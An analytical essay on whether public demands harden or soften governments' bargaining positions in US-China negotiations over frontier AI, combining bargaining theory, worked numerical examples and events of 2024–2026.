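# Do public demands harden or soften a state's position in negotiations over frontier AI?

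## What a demand is and what it can change

Governments negotiating over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them) sometimes say publicly what another government must do. Such a demand may make an agreement more or less likely. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly in disputes over territory, policy and nuclear weapons. The record on AI is short because the United States and China, which have the strongest models, held their first official talks on the subject in May 2024.

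An episode from September 2026 shows the difficulty. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) from the American public broadcaster KPBS. By 26 September the American and Chinese governments had agreed to open an official dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

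Beijing may not have changed its mind in twelve days, because what a government says in public and what it would accept in a negotiation can change independently. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo had responded to the essay's framing and had taken no position on any specific way to slow AI. On the day Guo spoke, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework warning of AI systems that improve themselves, which is one of Amodei's worries, as The Straits Times noted in *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. A dialogue also doesn't commit either country to slowing AI.

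### Terms

A demand is a statement by one government that another must change its behaviour, with or without a penalty for refusal. In April 2026, for example, Guo urged the United States to stop technological coercion against China (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). If the demanding state adds a penalty, stated or implied, the demand becomes a coercive threat. China's Commerce Ministry made such a threat on 9 September, when it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The ministry offered talks in the same statement (The Business Times, *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*, 2026).

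A government's bargaining position is the set of terms it would accept, whatever its spokesmen say. Washington might denounce every proposal to report AI accidents to Beijing and still sign one that covered only attacks on power grids. This is close to what Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, called a win-set, meaning all the agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote need not be formal, since ministries, interest groups, public opinion or an army can each block a deal. One of Putnam's examples is the Japanese military's part in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The concept therefore applies to China as well as to democracies. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war, Putnam notes, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each failed to win the necessary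 domestic support in one country or the other.

Suppose two governments are negotiating how quickly each must report a serious AI incident. The first insists on hearing within 48 hours, and the second needs at least 24 hours to find out what happened, so any deadline between 24 and 48 hours would suit both. Then the first government demands prompt reporting in a televised speech, and officials in the second decide that agreeing to anything faster than 72 hours would look like obedience. Now no deadline is acceptable to both. The speech has hardened the position of the second government, the target of the demand, by shrinking the set of terms it would accept. If the speech had instead persuaded those officials that they could report within 12 hours, it would have softened their position. The target might also reply angrily but still accept the same terms as before, in which case headlines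 about the reply would be no guide to the chance of a deal.

Resolve is the willingness of a government or a public to accept losses rather than give way. A government that would go without foreign chips for years sooner than admit inspectors has high resolve on inspection. The state making the demand cannot observe this resolve directly. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares that state to a poker player who sees only their own hand. If the state knew the target's resolve, it could make the demand that gained it the most. Since it doesn't, it may ask for too much and be refused, or ask for less than it could have got.

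An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers, mainly at home, for visibly backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which this damage grows as the public confrontation goes on. Before the September summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Arab News, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). If he later signed a limit on training, the audience cost would be the support he lost for going back on his word, not the support he lost because voters disliked the limit itself.

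An assurance is a promise not to punish the target, or press it further, if it complies. For example, Washington could promise no new chip sanctions as long as Beijing reports AI incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for a looser commitment. Both sides would avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks, with no condition attached.

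### Stopping, starting, and who is asking

A demand can require the target to stop an activity, as China's did in April, or to start one, such as reporting accidents or admitting inspectors. Research on threats usually distinguishes deterrent threats from compellent ones, a distinction that Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A deterrent threat warns a state against doing something it has not yet done, while a compellent threat presses it to change the existing state of affairs, whether by stopping or starting an activity. Scholars widely think compellent threats are less likely to work. A government can heed a deterrent threat by doing nothing and say it never meant to act, but it has to change its behavior visibly to comply with a compellent one.

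Sechser uses material facts to distinguish deterrence from compulsion. For instance, he leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed. He also grants that the two sides may disagree about the rightful status quo, so one may see as compulsion what the other considers deterrence. Frontier AI makes this problem worse because the status quo keeps changing. The leading country may see a freeze on training as leaving things as they are, while the country behind sees it as an order to stop catching up.

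Demands also differ in who hears them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, delivered the most explicit American threat privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. A private demand lets the target give in without others watching. Publicity can also ruin a bargain that both governments want. Putnam gives the example of the secret American deal with Iran to trade arms for hostages, which collapsed as soon as it became public.

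Sechser counts a threat only if the target believes that the other side's government authorised it, and Amodei's essay fails that test. On the day Beijing replied, Trump attacked calls for government action to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". The essay's request for chip restrictions was also addressed to Washington, not Beijing. Chinese state media nonetheless treated the appeal as a national manoeuvre, with China Daily describing support for Amodei's proposal from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A company's appeal can therefore cause some of the offence of a demand while leaving the target nobody to bargain with. Because the essay was not a government demand, Beijing's reply of 14 September is only indirect evidence of how it would answer one from the White House.

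### Why frontier AI is hard to bargain over

US and Chinese officials believe that a lead in AI could bring lasting military and economic power. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI the same weekend as Amodei's. It listed six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao wrote in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Chen also warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale, putting Chinese infrastructure at risk. A concession on speed is therefore more frightening than a tariff cut, because a country can raise a tariff again within a month but cannot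 recover a year of development if it slows down and later learns that its rival did not.

The technology also changes faster than diplomacy. By September 2026, more than two years had passed since the last official US-China dialogue on AI. In July, as Xiao recounts, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model so close to the American frontier that it shocked Silicon Valley. An agreement that names a level of ability may bind nobody, or everybody, by the time officials finalize it.

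Much of the work is also invisible from outside. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. In the dispute over distillation, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models "at an industrial scale". China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as common practice worldwide, so the two governments could not agree in public even on what had happened. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the problem because the developer has little control over the copies. Governments also don't know everything their own companies know. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers understand the newest risks but the state has the authority to act on them.

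### The parties and their requests

The main parties are the governments of the United States and China. The European Union matters too, because companies that sell AI in its market must follow its rules. The developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. They have to carry out whatever agreements their governments sign, and some lobby hard over them.

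Beijing and Washington have sometimes wanted different things from AI talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the earlier dialogue as one pillar of a steadier relationship with Washington, much like past climate talks. Washington treated it as a way to manage security risks.

Limits on training would be the largest concession one government might ask of another, because they directly affect who leads in AI. Neither government took up Amodei's call for them in September. A milder demand is that developers run agreed safety tests before releasing a model to the public. Xiao thinks the two countries could converge on what to expect of such tests. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington research institute, would postpone "red lines" and restrictions on release until a gradual process has rebuilt some trust.

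A state that demands incident warnings is asking for less. The United States proposed a notification mechanism before the September summit and secured agreement on a channel. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, had argued for this sort of modest arrangement, with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modeled on an existing agreement between the U.S. and Chinese armed forces on safety at sea.

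On access to chips, the demand comes from China, which wants relief from US export controls. These limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) lists preventing new controls among Beijing's aims at the May summit. American negotiators kept the controls off the agenda when they discussed AI in September. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organization, the Chinese side asks what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

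Inspection is the most intrusive request. Amodei has proposed that each lab host an independent evaluator with ongoing access to training. Zhao says Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms, but current rules don't give outside evaluators a permanent place in labs. Letting in a rival state's inspectors would go well beyond either arrangement.

### Why history gives no clean answer

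Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what terms Beijing privately held on 11 September or a week later, so we can't tell whether the September appeals changed them. Xiao, writing from Beijing, says that China has not even published a clear agenda for the talks. The timing of the talks is little help, because they were planned before the appeals. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue in May, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and by July, according to Quartz (2026), Chinese officials were about to work out which ministries to send. The talks would probably have gone ahead even if Amodei had written nothing. The quarrel may have narrowed what Beijing would discuss there, or it may have had no effect.

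Older cases have the same defect and a larger one, which is that governments choose when to make demands and of whom. Sechser collected 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force a change in another state's conduct. Of the 242 pairings of threatener and target, the target was a minor power in 206, and both states were major powers in only 20. A success rate from such data describes demands that leaders thought worth making, mostly against weaker states, so it is a poor guide to demands between Washington and Beijing. Some of the demands were also insincere. In July 1914, Austria hoped that Serbia would refuse its ultimatum and give it a pretext for war.

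Timing can make a tactic look worse than it is. In *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, Glick-Unterman (2020) used more than 124,000 archival documents to list the threats and mobilisations that American presidents had used since 1970 to make other states change course. Past a certain point, the costlier the signal, the less likely the target was to give in. The paper's case studies of the two Iraq wars suggest that this was because presidents used the costliest signals when persuasion was already failing, rather than because strong signals backfire.

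Audience costs also have a selection problem. If they are large, leaders anticipate them and avoid backing down, so researchers can rarely measure the punishment. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) report in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some scholars have therefore called these costs the "dark matter" of political science. Targets also sometimes act for unrelated reasons when they do what the demanding state wanted. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, long after the threat of force had faded, and Sechser rightly does not count that as a success.

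No single kind of evidence avoids all of these problems. The diplomatic record on AI covers the right parties and subject, but it spans less than three years and consists almost entirely of what officials chose to say publicly. Histories of nuclear negotiations can draw on archives and memoirs that eventually reveal what leaders would have accepted. But they offer few cases, and inspectors can measure enriched uranium in a way that nobody can yet measure progress in AI. Datasets of past threats provide quantitative evidence, but governments chose which threats to make, so the cases aren't random. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher randomly assigns who reads about a foreign demand, so a difference in the answers can be attributed to the demand. But the respondents are citizens imagining a crisis, and inferring a government's terms from their anger requires a further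 argument. Formal models contain no observations, but researchers can use them to work out what must be true of two governments, and of what each knows about the other, for a public demand to widen or narrow the range of terms both could accept.

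## Formal models: how publicity changes what each side can accept

A negotiator who cannot retreat has an advantage over one who can. Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, since every buyer says something like it. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers selling for $16,000 to not selling has to take $16,000.

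Governments can make a similar bet with their own voters. Say a president announces on television that he will never relax chip controls unless China admits inspectors to its AI labs. This is a public commitment, a statement that leaves a negotiator worse off if he accepts less than he demanded. The president has deliberately narrowed the terms he can accept, and if Beijing wants any deal on chips, it must choose from those that remain. Putnam made the same point about win-sets: a negotiator whose public would approve almost anything is easy to push around, while one with a small win-set can truthfully say that he has no room to concede. Schelling also saw the danger that if both negotiators bind themselves to positions that don't overlap, neither can sign a deal.

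Fearon used audience costs to explain how a government can prove its resolve. Every government has a reason to exaggerate its resolve and can do so privately without penalty, so private boasts prove little. Withdrawing a public threat is politically damaging, so a government that never meant to act is less willing to make one. Because the damage grows with time, bluffers tend to drop out early, and a target whose rival keeps escalating has good reason to think the rival is serious. But if the confrontation lasts long enough, both leaders would lose more by backing down than by fighting, and then war is certain.

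Schelling's argument holds even if each side knows everything about the other, whereas Fearon's holds only if the target is unsure whether the other side would carry out its threat. If Beijing is already certain that Washington would cut off its chip supply, it learns nothing new from a public threat to do so.

### When both governments commit

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, modeled what happens when both negotiators can use Schelling's tactic. Before the talks, each negotiator can publicly promise constituents at home at least a certain share of the benefits. The two then exchange offers until they settle. A negotiator is penalized politically at home only if they settle for less than the promised share.

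A simple formula shows how a promise can give a negotiator leverage. Suppose her payoff is the share she gets, minus two-thirds of a point for every point by which she falls short of her promise. Giving up one more point then lowers her payoff by one and two-thirds points if she is already below her promise, compared with one point if she has promised nothing. She therefore holds out harder, and because her opponent knows this, she gets a better deal.

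But the opponent can reason the same way. Leventoğlu and Tarar found that making a public demand is each negotiator's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that does best whatever the other one does. If the two face fairly similar penalties for breaking their promises, they make demands so high that no agreement can satisfy both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if they could agree in advance to make no public demands.

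Suppose Washington and Beijing are dividing 100 points of benefit, and each can either stay silent or publicly promise to get 65. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from the article. Washington's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Beijing stays silent | Beijing commits to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington stays silent** | 50, 50 | 35, 65 |
| **Washington commits to 65** | 65, 35 | 40, 40 |

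If neither commits, they split the benefits equally. If only Washington commits, Beijing is assumed to settle for 35 rather than have no deal. If both commit, each side gets 50, which is 15 points less than its leader promised. Each leader loses two-thirds of a point for every point of shortfall, or 10 in total, leaving 40.

Committing raises Washington's payoff from 50 to 65 if Beijing stays silent, and from 35 to 40 if Beijing also commits. So Washington commits either way, and Beijing does too by the same reasoning. Each ends up with 40, although each would have had 50 if both had stayed silent. The 20 points they lose between them are the political damage that both leaders suffer at home for signing a reasonable compromise.

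Whether a public demand softens the target thus depends on whether the target can make one of its own. When only Washington commits, Beijing softens and accepts a share it would otherwise have resisted. When Beijing commits too, its position hardens again and Washington loses most of its advantage. A researcher who looked only at the period between Washington's announcement and Beijing's would conclude that public demands work.

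Leventoğlu and Tarar see escaping this trap as a reason to negotiate in secret. But each government would still be tempted to go public. In the table, a government that expects its rival to stay quiet gains 15 points by briefing the press. Two governments that expect to negotiate again may resist, because one leak would ruin the arrangement for later rounds. Governments that expect only one important deal have less reason to hold back.

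The trap also depends on the two governments facing similar penalties at home for backing down. Suppose Beijing could break its promise with almost no penalty, while Washington still lost two-thirds of a point for each point it fell short. If both promise 65, they might settle at 62 for Washington and 38 for Beijing, because Washington has more to lose from giving ground. Washington loses 2 points for its shortfall of 3 and keeps 60, compared with 50 in private talks, so it has no reason to agree to keep the talks private. The government that would suffer more at home from backing down gains more from publicity and is therefore less likely to give it up.

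So far, the two governments always reach some agreement, and publicity only reduces its value to them. This changes once each has a tolerable alternative to agreement. In a later article, *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu analyze the commitment tactic when that alternative is war. In a negotiation over frontier AI, the alternative is to keep building without an agreement. Suppose each government values that alternative at 42 points, and its leader faces no penalty at home for walking away, since he has kept his word. A private 50–50 deal would give each government 50 points. But once both have promised 65, an equal split is worth only 40 to each, and no other division gives both of them 42. The talks fail, even though both governments would have preferred the private deal.

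This could happen with a limit on training, because a country that leads in AI development may think that racing on is nearly as good as a fair agreement. A deal to report serious AI incidents can survive more public posturing, though, because the alternative to agreement is poor. Neither country gains much from not hearing about the other's accidents.

### When the target has an audience too

A target's leader may lose support for publicly obeying a foreign government, even if the target never promised to resist. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, built this into a model of crisis bargaining in which both the government making the threat and the government receiving it have domestic audiences. Earlier audience-cost models had suggested that leaders must make threats publicly, because the target knows that a private threat can be quietly dropped. Kurizaki accepted that this makes private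 threats less credible, but found that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because secrecy protects the target's leader from punishment at home for giving in.

His historical example is the US-British dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know through private letters that he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself if the tribunal deadlocked. The British judge on the tribunal then voted with its three American members. The ruling infuriated Canadians, but the British government did not have to answer the charge that it had obeyed an American ultimatum. It is hard to prove that the letters decided the judge's vote, so the case illustrates how the mechanism could work but is not evidence of how often it does.

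A simple rule captures the target's choice. It leaves out much of Kurizaki's game, in which the threatening government also has decisions to make, but it keeps the part that matters here. The target yields if

*cost of conceding + audience cost of conceding < expected cost of refusing.*

The cost of conceding is what the target gives up by doing what the other government asks, including any further demands it thinks a concession would invite. The audience cost is the additional political damage from being seen to concede under pressure. The expected cost of refusing is the penalty multiplied by the target's estimate of the chance that it will follow.

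Suppose Washington wants Beijing to report serious AI incidents and threatens new chip sanctions if it refuses. Beijing would lose 30 units by complying and 80 if sanctioned. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington would impose the sanctions, so its expected loss from refusing is 40. If Washington makes the demand privately, Beijing complies, because 30 is less than 40. Now suppose Washington makes the same demand publicly, with the same sanctions and the same chance of imposing them, but the Chinese leadership would lose another 15 at home by complying. The loss from complying rises to 45, so Beijing refuses.

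Publicity can also help Washington, for the reason Fearon gave. Beijing may take a public threat more seriously if Washington would look weak after dropping it. Beijing will agree in public only if publicity raises the expected penalty for refusing from 40 to above 45. With a penalty of 80, Beijing's estimate of the chance of sanctions would have to rise from 50 to more than 56 percent.

However, an increase of 5 would only offset the effect of publicity on this one demand. In private, Beijing would have accepted any concession costing less than 40. If the public threat raises the expected cost of refusing to 46, Beijing must still subtract the audience cost of 15, so it accepts only concessions costing less than 31, which is a harder position than it held in private. For publicity to soften Beijing's position, the expected cost of refusing must rise by more than the full audience cost of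 15. Beijing's estimate of the chance of sanctions would have to rise from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

| How Washington makes the demand | Chance of sanctions, as Beijing sees it | Expected cost of refusing | Beijing accepts concessions costing less than | Response to a demand costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately | 50% | 40 | 40 | Yields |
| Publicly, no more believable | 50% | 40 | 25 | Refuses |
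| Publicly, somewhat more believable | 60% | 48 | 33 | Yields |
| Publicly, much more believable | 75% | 60 | 45 | Yields |

In the third row, Washington publicly demands incident reports and gets them. Beijing would also have agreed to a private demand, which would have left it 7 more points of room for other concessions. An observer would probably still credit the public pressure for the agreement.

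The same arithmetic illustrates how Kurizaki's private threat can match a public one. If Beijing were certain that Washington would carry out a public threat, it would expect to lose 80 by refusing and would accept concessions worth up to 65. It would accept the same concessions under a private threat that it thought 81 percent likely to be carried out. When the target already mostly believes the threat, publicity adds little credibility but still brings the full audience cost.

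Much therefore depends on how far publicity raises the target's estimate. Takei (2024), in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, found that American survey respondents thought public threats only slightly better evidence than private ones that a country would stand firm. Foreign ministries may judge threats differently from ordinary citizens, but if they judge them similarly, making a threat public probably wouldn't raise the estimate from 50 to 69 percent.

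A private threat has to be somewhat credible without the help of publicity, and rival governments have little trust in each other. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes several explanations of how messages can persuade even when sending them carries no penalty. One, from the political scientist Anne Sartori, is that a government needs others to believe it in later disputes, so it has a reason not to bluff. Trager also observes that when two sides are highly adversarial, threats that carry no penalty for the sender sometimes have no effect on the other side's perceptions. This is a problem for private diplomacy between Washington and Beijing. In the example, if Beijing saw only a 30 percent chance that a private threat would be carried out, its expected loss from refusing would be 24, and it would reject a demand that meant a loss of 30.

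Privacy is also never complete, because officials brief journalists and rivals within a government have reasons to expose a concession. If Beijing thinks the private demand might leak, it has to multiply the audience cost by the chance of a leak and add the result to the cost of conceding. With a cost of conceding of 30, an audience cost of 15 and an expected cost of refusing of 40, Beijing still concedes as long as it puts the chance of a leak below two-thirds. A back channel can therefore be worth using even if it is fairly likely to leak. But if conceding cost 38 instead of 30, a leak risk of only 14 percent would be enough to make Beijing refuse.

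Secrecy hides the demand but may not hide the concession. If China stopped building a large data centre after a private demand from Washington, satellites would show it, but the government could give a domestic reason, such as power shortages. If Washington had demanded the halt in public, few people would believe that explanation. A government that sends incident reports through a closed channel needs no explanation, because outsiders see neither the demand nor the compliance.

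### When audience costs are small

Fearon's signal works only if backing down hurts enough to deter bluffers. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't hurt enough. In the model, a defender holds something a challenger wants, and the challenger can't tell whether the defender values it enough to fight for it. Before the challenger acts, the defender can stake its reputation on resisting, up to some maximum audience cost.

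One of their numerical examples shows when a weak defender will bluff. The prize is worth 0.8 to the weak defender, which would rather lose it than fight for it. The largest audience cost it can create is 0.6. If a believable promise to fight would deter 40 percent of challengers, bluffing brings an expected gain of 0.32 (a 40 percent chance of keeping 0.8) and an expected loss of 0.36 (a 60 percent chance of losing 0.6 by backing down in public), so the weak defender is better off staying quiet. If the promise would deter two-thirds of challengers, the expected gain rises to about 0.53 and the expected loss falls to 0.2. The weak defender then makes the same promise as a strong one, and challengers discount the promise because they know this.

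Bluffing makes war more likely in the model. A challenger that would never attack a defender it knew to be strong sometimes attacks because the defender may be weak, and sometimes the defender turns out to be strong. Larger audience costs can remove the bluffing, but they can also lead to more wars. In the example with two in three challengers, the audience cost would have to reach 1.02 to remove the bluffing, and at that level even the weak defender would fight rather than retreat.

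The ability to create somewhat larger audience costs can even hurt a government. When the costs are so small that every weak defender bluffs, raising them slightly doesn't help a challenger tell weak defenders from strong ones, because both still make the same speech. But a weak defender then loses more when a challenger calls its bluff.

This is a model of deterrence, so it must be adapted to apply to a compellent demand, such as one to admit inspectors to AI labs. In the model, the other side also has no audience that would punish it for holding back. But the problem of bluffing still applies. If Beijing suspects that an American threat is a bluff, it may refuse in order to find out. If Washington meant it, both countries end up with sanctions that a clearer signal would have avoided.

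Sawada and colleagues propose a different way to signal, in which a government binds itself by law to take specified burdensome steps if it later finds that the stakes are high, but remains free to fight or back down. They compare this with the American DEFCON system, which ties levels of military readiness to levels of threat. Because the rule fixes in advance which steps go with which level of resolve, the steps can be informative even if they impose little burden. For AI, a comparable law might fix how the government reviews chip licences after a serious incident. Such a law would let a rival learn something about American resolve without committing a president to a particular outcome. It would need to be specific, though, because if a president could choose when to apply it, applying it would be no more informative than making a speech.

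### Do these costs exist in Beijing and Washington?

All of these arguments depend on leaders suffering for backing down. That seems doubtful in China, where Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, but the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that in many authoritarian states other members of the elite can punish a leader who embarrasses the country. Sawada and colleagues count her article, along with later work by Li and Chen on public opinion in an authoritarian state, among the studies consistent with audience costs. They consider the evidence much weaker that these costs are usually large enough to stop a leader from backing down. That weakness matters less for the acceptance rule than for Fearon's model, which requires a cost large enough to deter bluffers or force a leader to fight. Under the acceptance rule, a small cost is enough to make the target refuse a demand it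 would otherwise have only just accepted.

The Chinese government also has more control than most over what its citizens hear about a foreign demand. It can keep an American statement out of the news, which lowers the audience cost of complying, or have state media attack it, which raises that cost. In September, Chinese state media chose to publicise and condemn Amodei's appeal. In the models' terms, a government that does this is making a commitment of its own, so the audience cost is partly a bargaining move and not just a fixed feature of Chinese politics. An angry campaign in the Chinese press is therefore some evidence that Beijing intends to refuse, while silence after a public American demand may mean that it is keeping the option of agreeing.

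Donald Trump, by contrast, is answerable to voters, but he reverses himself so often that they may have stopped minding. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), using a survey experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition. They varied whether the leader who made a threat and then backed down was Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by saying the retreat was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted that justification.

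The experiment took place before Trump had any record in office, so respondents were not judging his later reversals. The finding about justifications applies, if anything, more strongly to AI, because the technology changes so quickly that a president will nearly always have a new development to point to. If Trump dropped his opposition to limits on training, he could say that a new model had changed the facts. Beijing can foresee that excuse too, so the original promise would give him less leverage.

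If that is right, Washington's public demands on AI have limited force as commitments but can still impose the full audience cost on Beijing. That is close to the worst combination for the demanding state. In the acceptance rule, the expected cost of refusing barely moves, while the cost of conceding rises by 15. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, when both governments make public promises, the advantage goes to the one that would face the larger audience cost for breaking its word. Nobody has measured whether that is Xi's government or Trump's, and the answer may differ by issue. A Chinese leader might face a large audience cost for admitting American inspectors and a very small one for agreeing to report accidents.

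The table of 100 points also assumes that whatever one government gains, the other must give up. This fits export controls, where each chip that Washington withholds is one that Beijing lacks. It fits safety measures less well. China's own standards body has warned of AI systems that improve themselves, so Beijing may want some precautions for its own sake, in which case conceding would benefit it. Suppose that adopting a certain safety test is worth 10 points to Beijing even without any threat. In private it would agree at once. If Washington publicly orders it to adopt the test, and obeying loses the leadership 15 points at home, agreeing leaves Beijing 5 points worse off than ignoring the order. Beijing would then refuse a measure it wanted, unless Washington attached a penalty for refusing that Beijing expected to exceed 5 points.

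## Why a state may refuse a demand it could afford to meet

Making a demand privately spares the target's leader the embarrassment of being seen to obey, but it doesn't stop the other government from demanding more later. Suppose Washington quietly asks Beijing for AI incident reports, and Beijing is sure that refusing would bring new chip sanctions. Beijing may still refuse if it expects the sanctions even if it complies, or expects Washington to demand inspectors next. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the other person believes that stopping will save him.

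The acceptance rule in the previous section assumed that complying would end the danger of sanctions. If it might not, the target of a private demand yields only if

*cost of conceding < penalty × (chance of the penalty after refusing − chance of the penalty after complying).*

In the earlier example, Beijing would lose 80 units from sanctions and 30 from providing incident reports, and it saw a 50 percent chance of sanctions if it refused. If it sees a 10 percent chance of sanctions even after complying, then complying reduces its expected loss from sanctions by 32 units, and it yields. At 20 percent the reduction is 24, and it refuses. Now suppose Congress writes the sanctions into law, which raises the chance of sanctions after a refusal to 90 percent. If the law also makes them hard for a president to withhold, so that the chance after complying rises to 60 percent, the reduction is still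 24 and Beijing still refuses.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat believable tend to weaken its promise not to carry the threat out if the target complies. One cause is using the same penalty to enforce several demands. In September 2023 Iran freed five American detainees, and in return Washington let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move to Qatar. The next month, before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Iran had kept its side of the deal but lost the payment over a separate dispute. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that a state that yields on one gets relief from the penalty tied to it.

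Targets also worry about people the negotiator doesn't control. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, so Moscow could no longer count on a deal with the White House to bring relief. A president who threatened sanctions to get AI incident reports from Beijing would have to show that Congress wouldn't impose them even if Beijing complied.

A concession can even give the demanding state new grounds to punish the target. A Chinese report of an AI accident might reveal a more capable model than Washington thought China had, or chips that China was not supposed to have. Pauly suggests the demanding state first tell the target what the demanding state already knows, so the target can see how little an admission would add to that. This is hard with AI because governments know little about each other's labs.

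### Why strength can make coercion harder

In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded islands, border territory and a naval base from Finland, a far weaker country. The Finns refused, the Red Army attacked on 30 November, and after more than three months of fighting Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally asked for.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses this crisis to explain why threats against weak states often fail. A state that gives in gets a reputation for it, which invites further demands, so it may fight to avoid a loss it could bear. The stronger state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. In Sechser's model, though, military strength makes a state more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so to offer too little. Suppose incident reports would mean a loss of 10 units for Beijing, but it thinks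 that agreeing would bring later demands and a further loss of 40. Beijing is then weighing a loss of 50, but Washington sees only the loss of 10 and may take a refusal for plain hostility.

*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents a model in which a stronger state makes larger and riskier demands, while a state that believes its target is resolute demands less and so succeeds more often. Stalin had several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, but he conceded little because he didn't expect the Finns to stand up to him.

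Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used more than 200 coercive threats to test the idea that states resist demands to avoid inviting more. Targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect another challenge later. This fits the theory, but such data can't show what the targets feared, because a state with a long military reach is more likely to return with new demands and can also do more damage now.

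There are other explanations for the failures of strong states. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that threatening it no longer proves American resolve. In his review of the book, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser asked why anyone would doubt that a country will use force if doing so requires so little sacrifice. In his reading, Muammar Qaddafi defied the United States in 2011 because President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops. If he is right about Libya, the weak threat was enough to make that attempt fail, and better assurances would not have changed the outcome.

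China is stronger than Finland and can retaliate against American sanctions. But a strong state can also fear further demands, because that fear depends on whether it expects to face the same rival again over similar questions. The likely demands over AI closely resemble one another. A government that has agreed to report incidents can expect a request for its safety test results, and then a request to let someone check them.

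### An experiment with a Chinese demand

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler reason for resistance than Sechser's. In their account, the target has concluded that the stronger state will press intolerable demands whatever the target does, so it may as well keep what it has. It isn't trying to build a reputation, as it is in Sechser's account. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that once American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao thought war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint.

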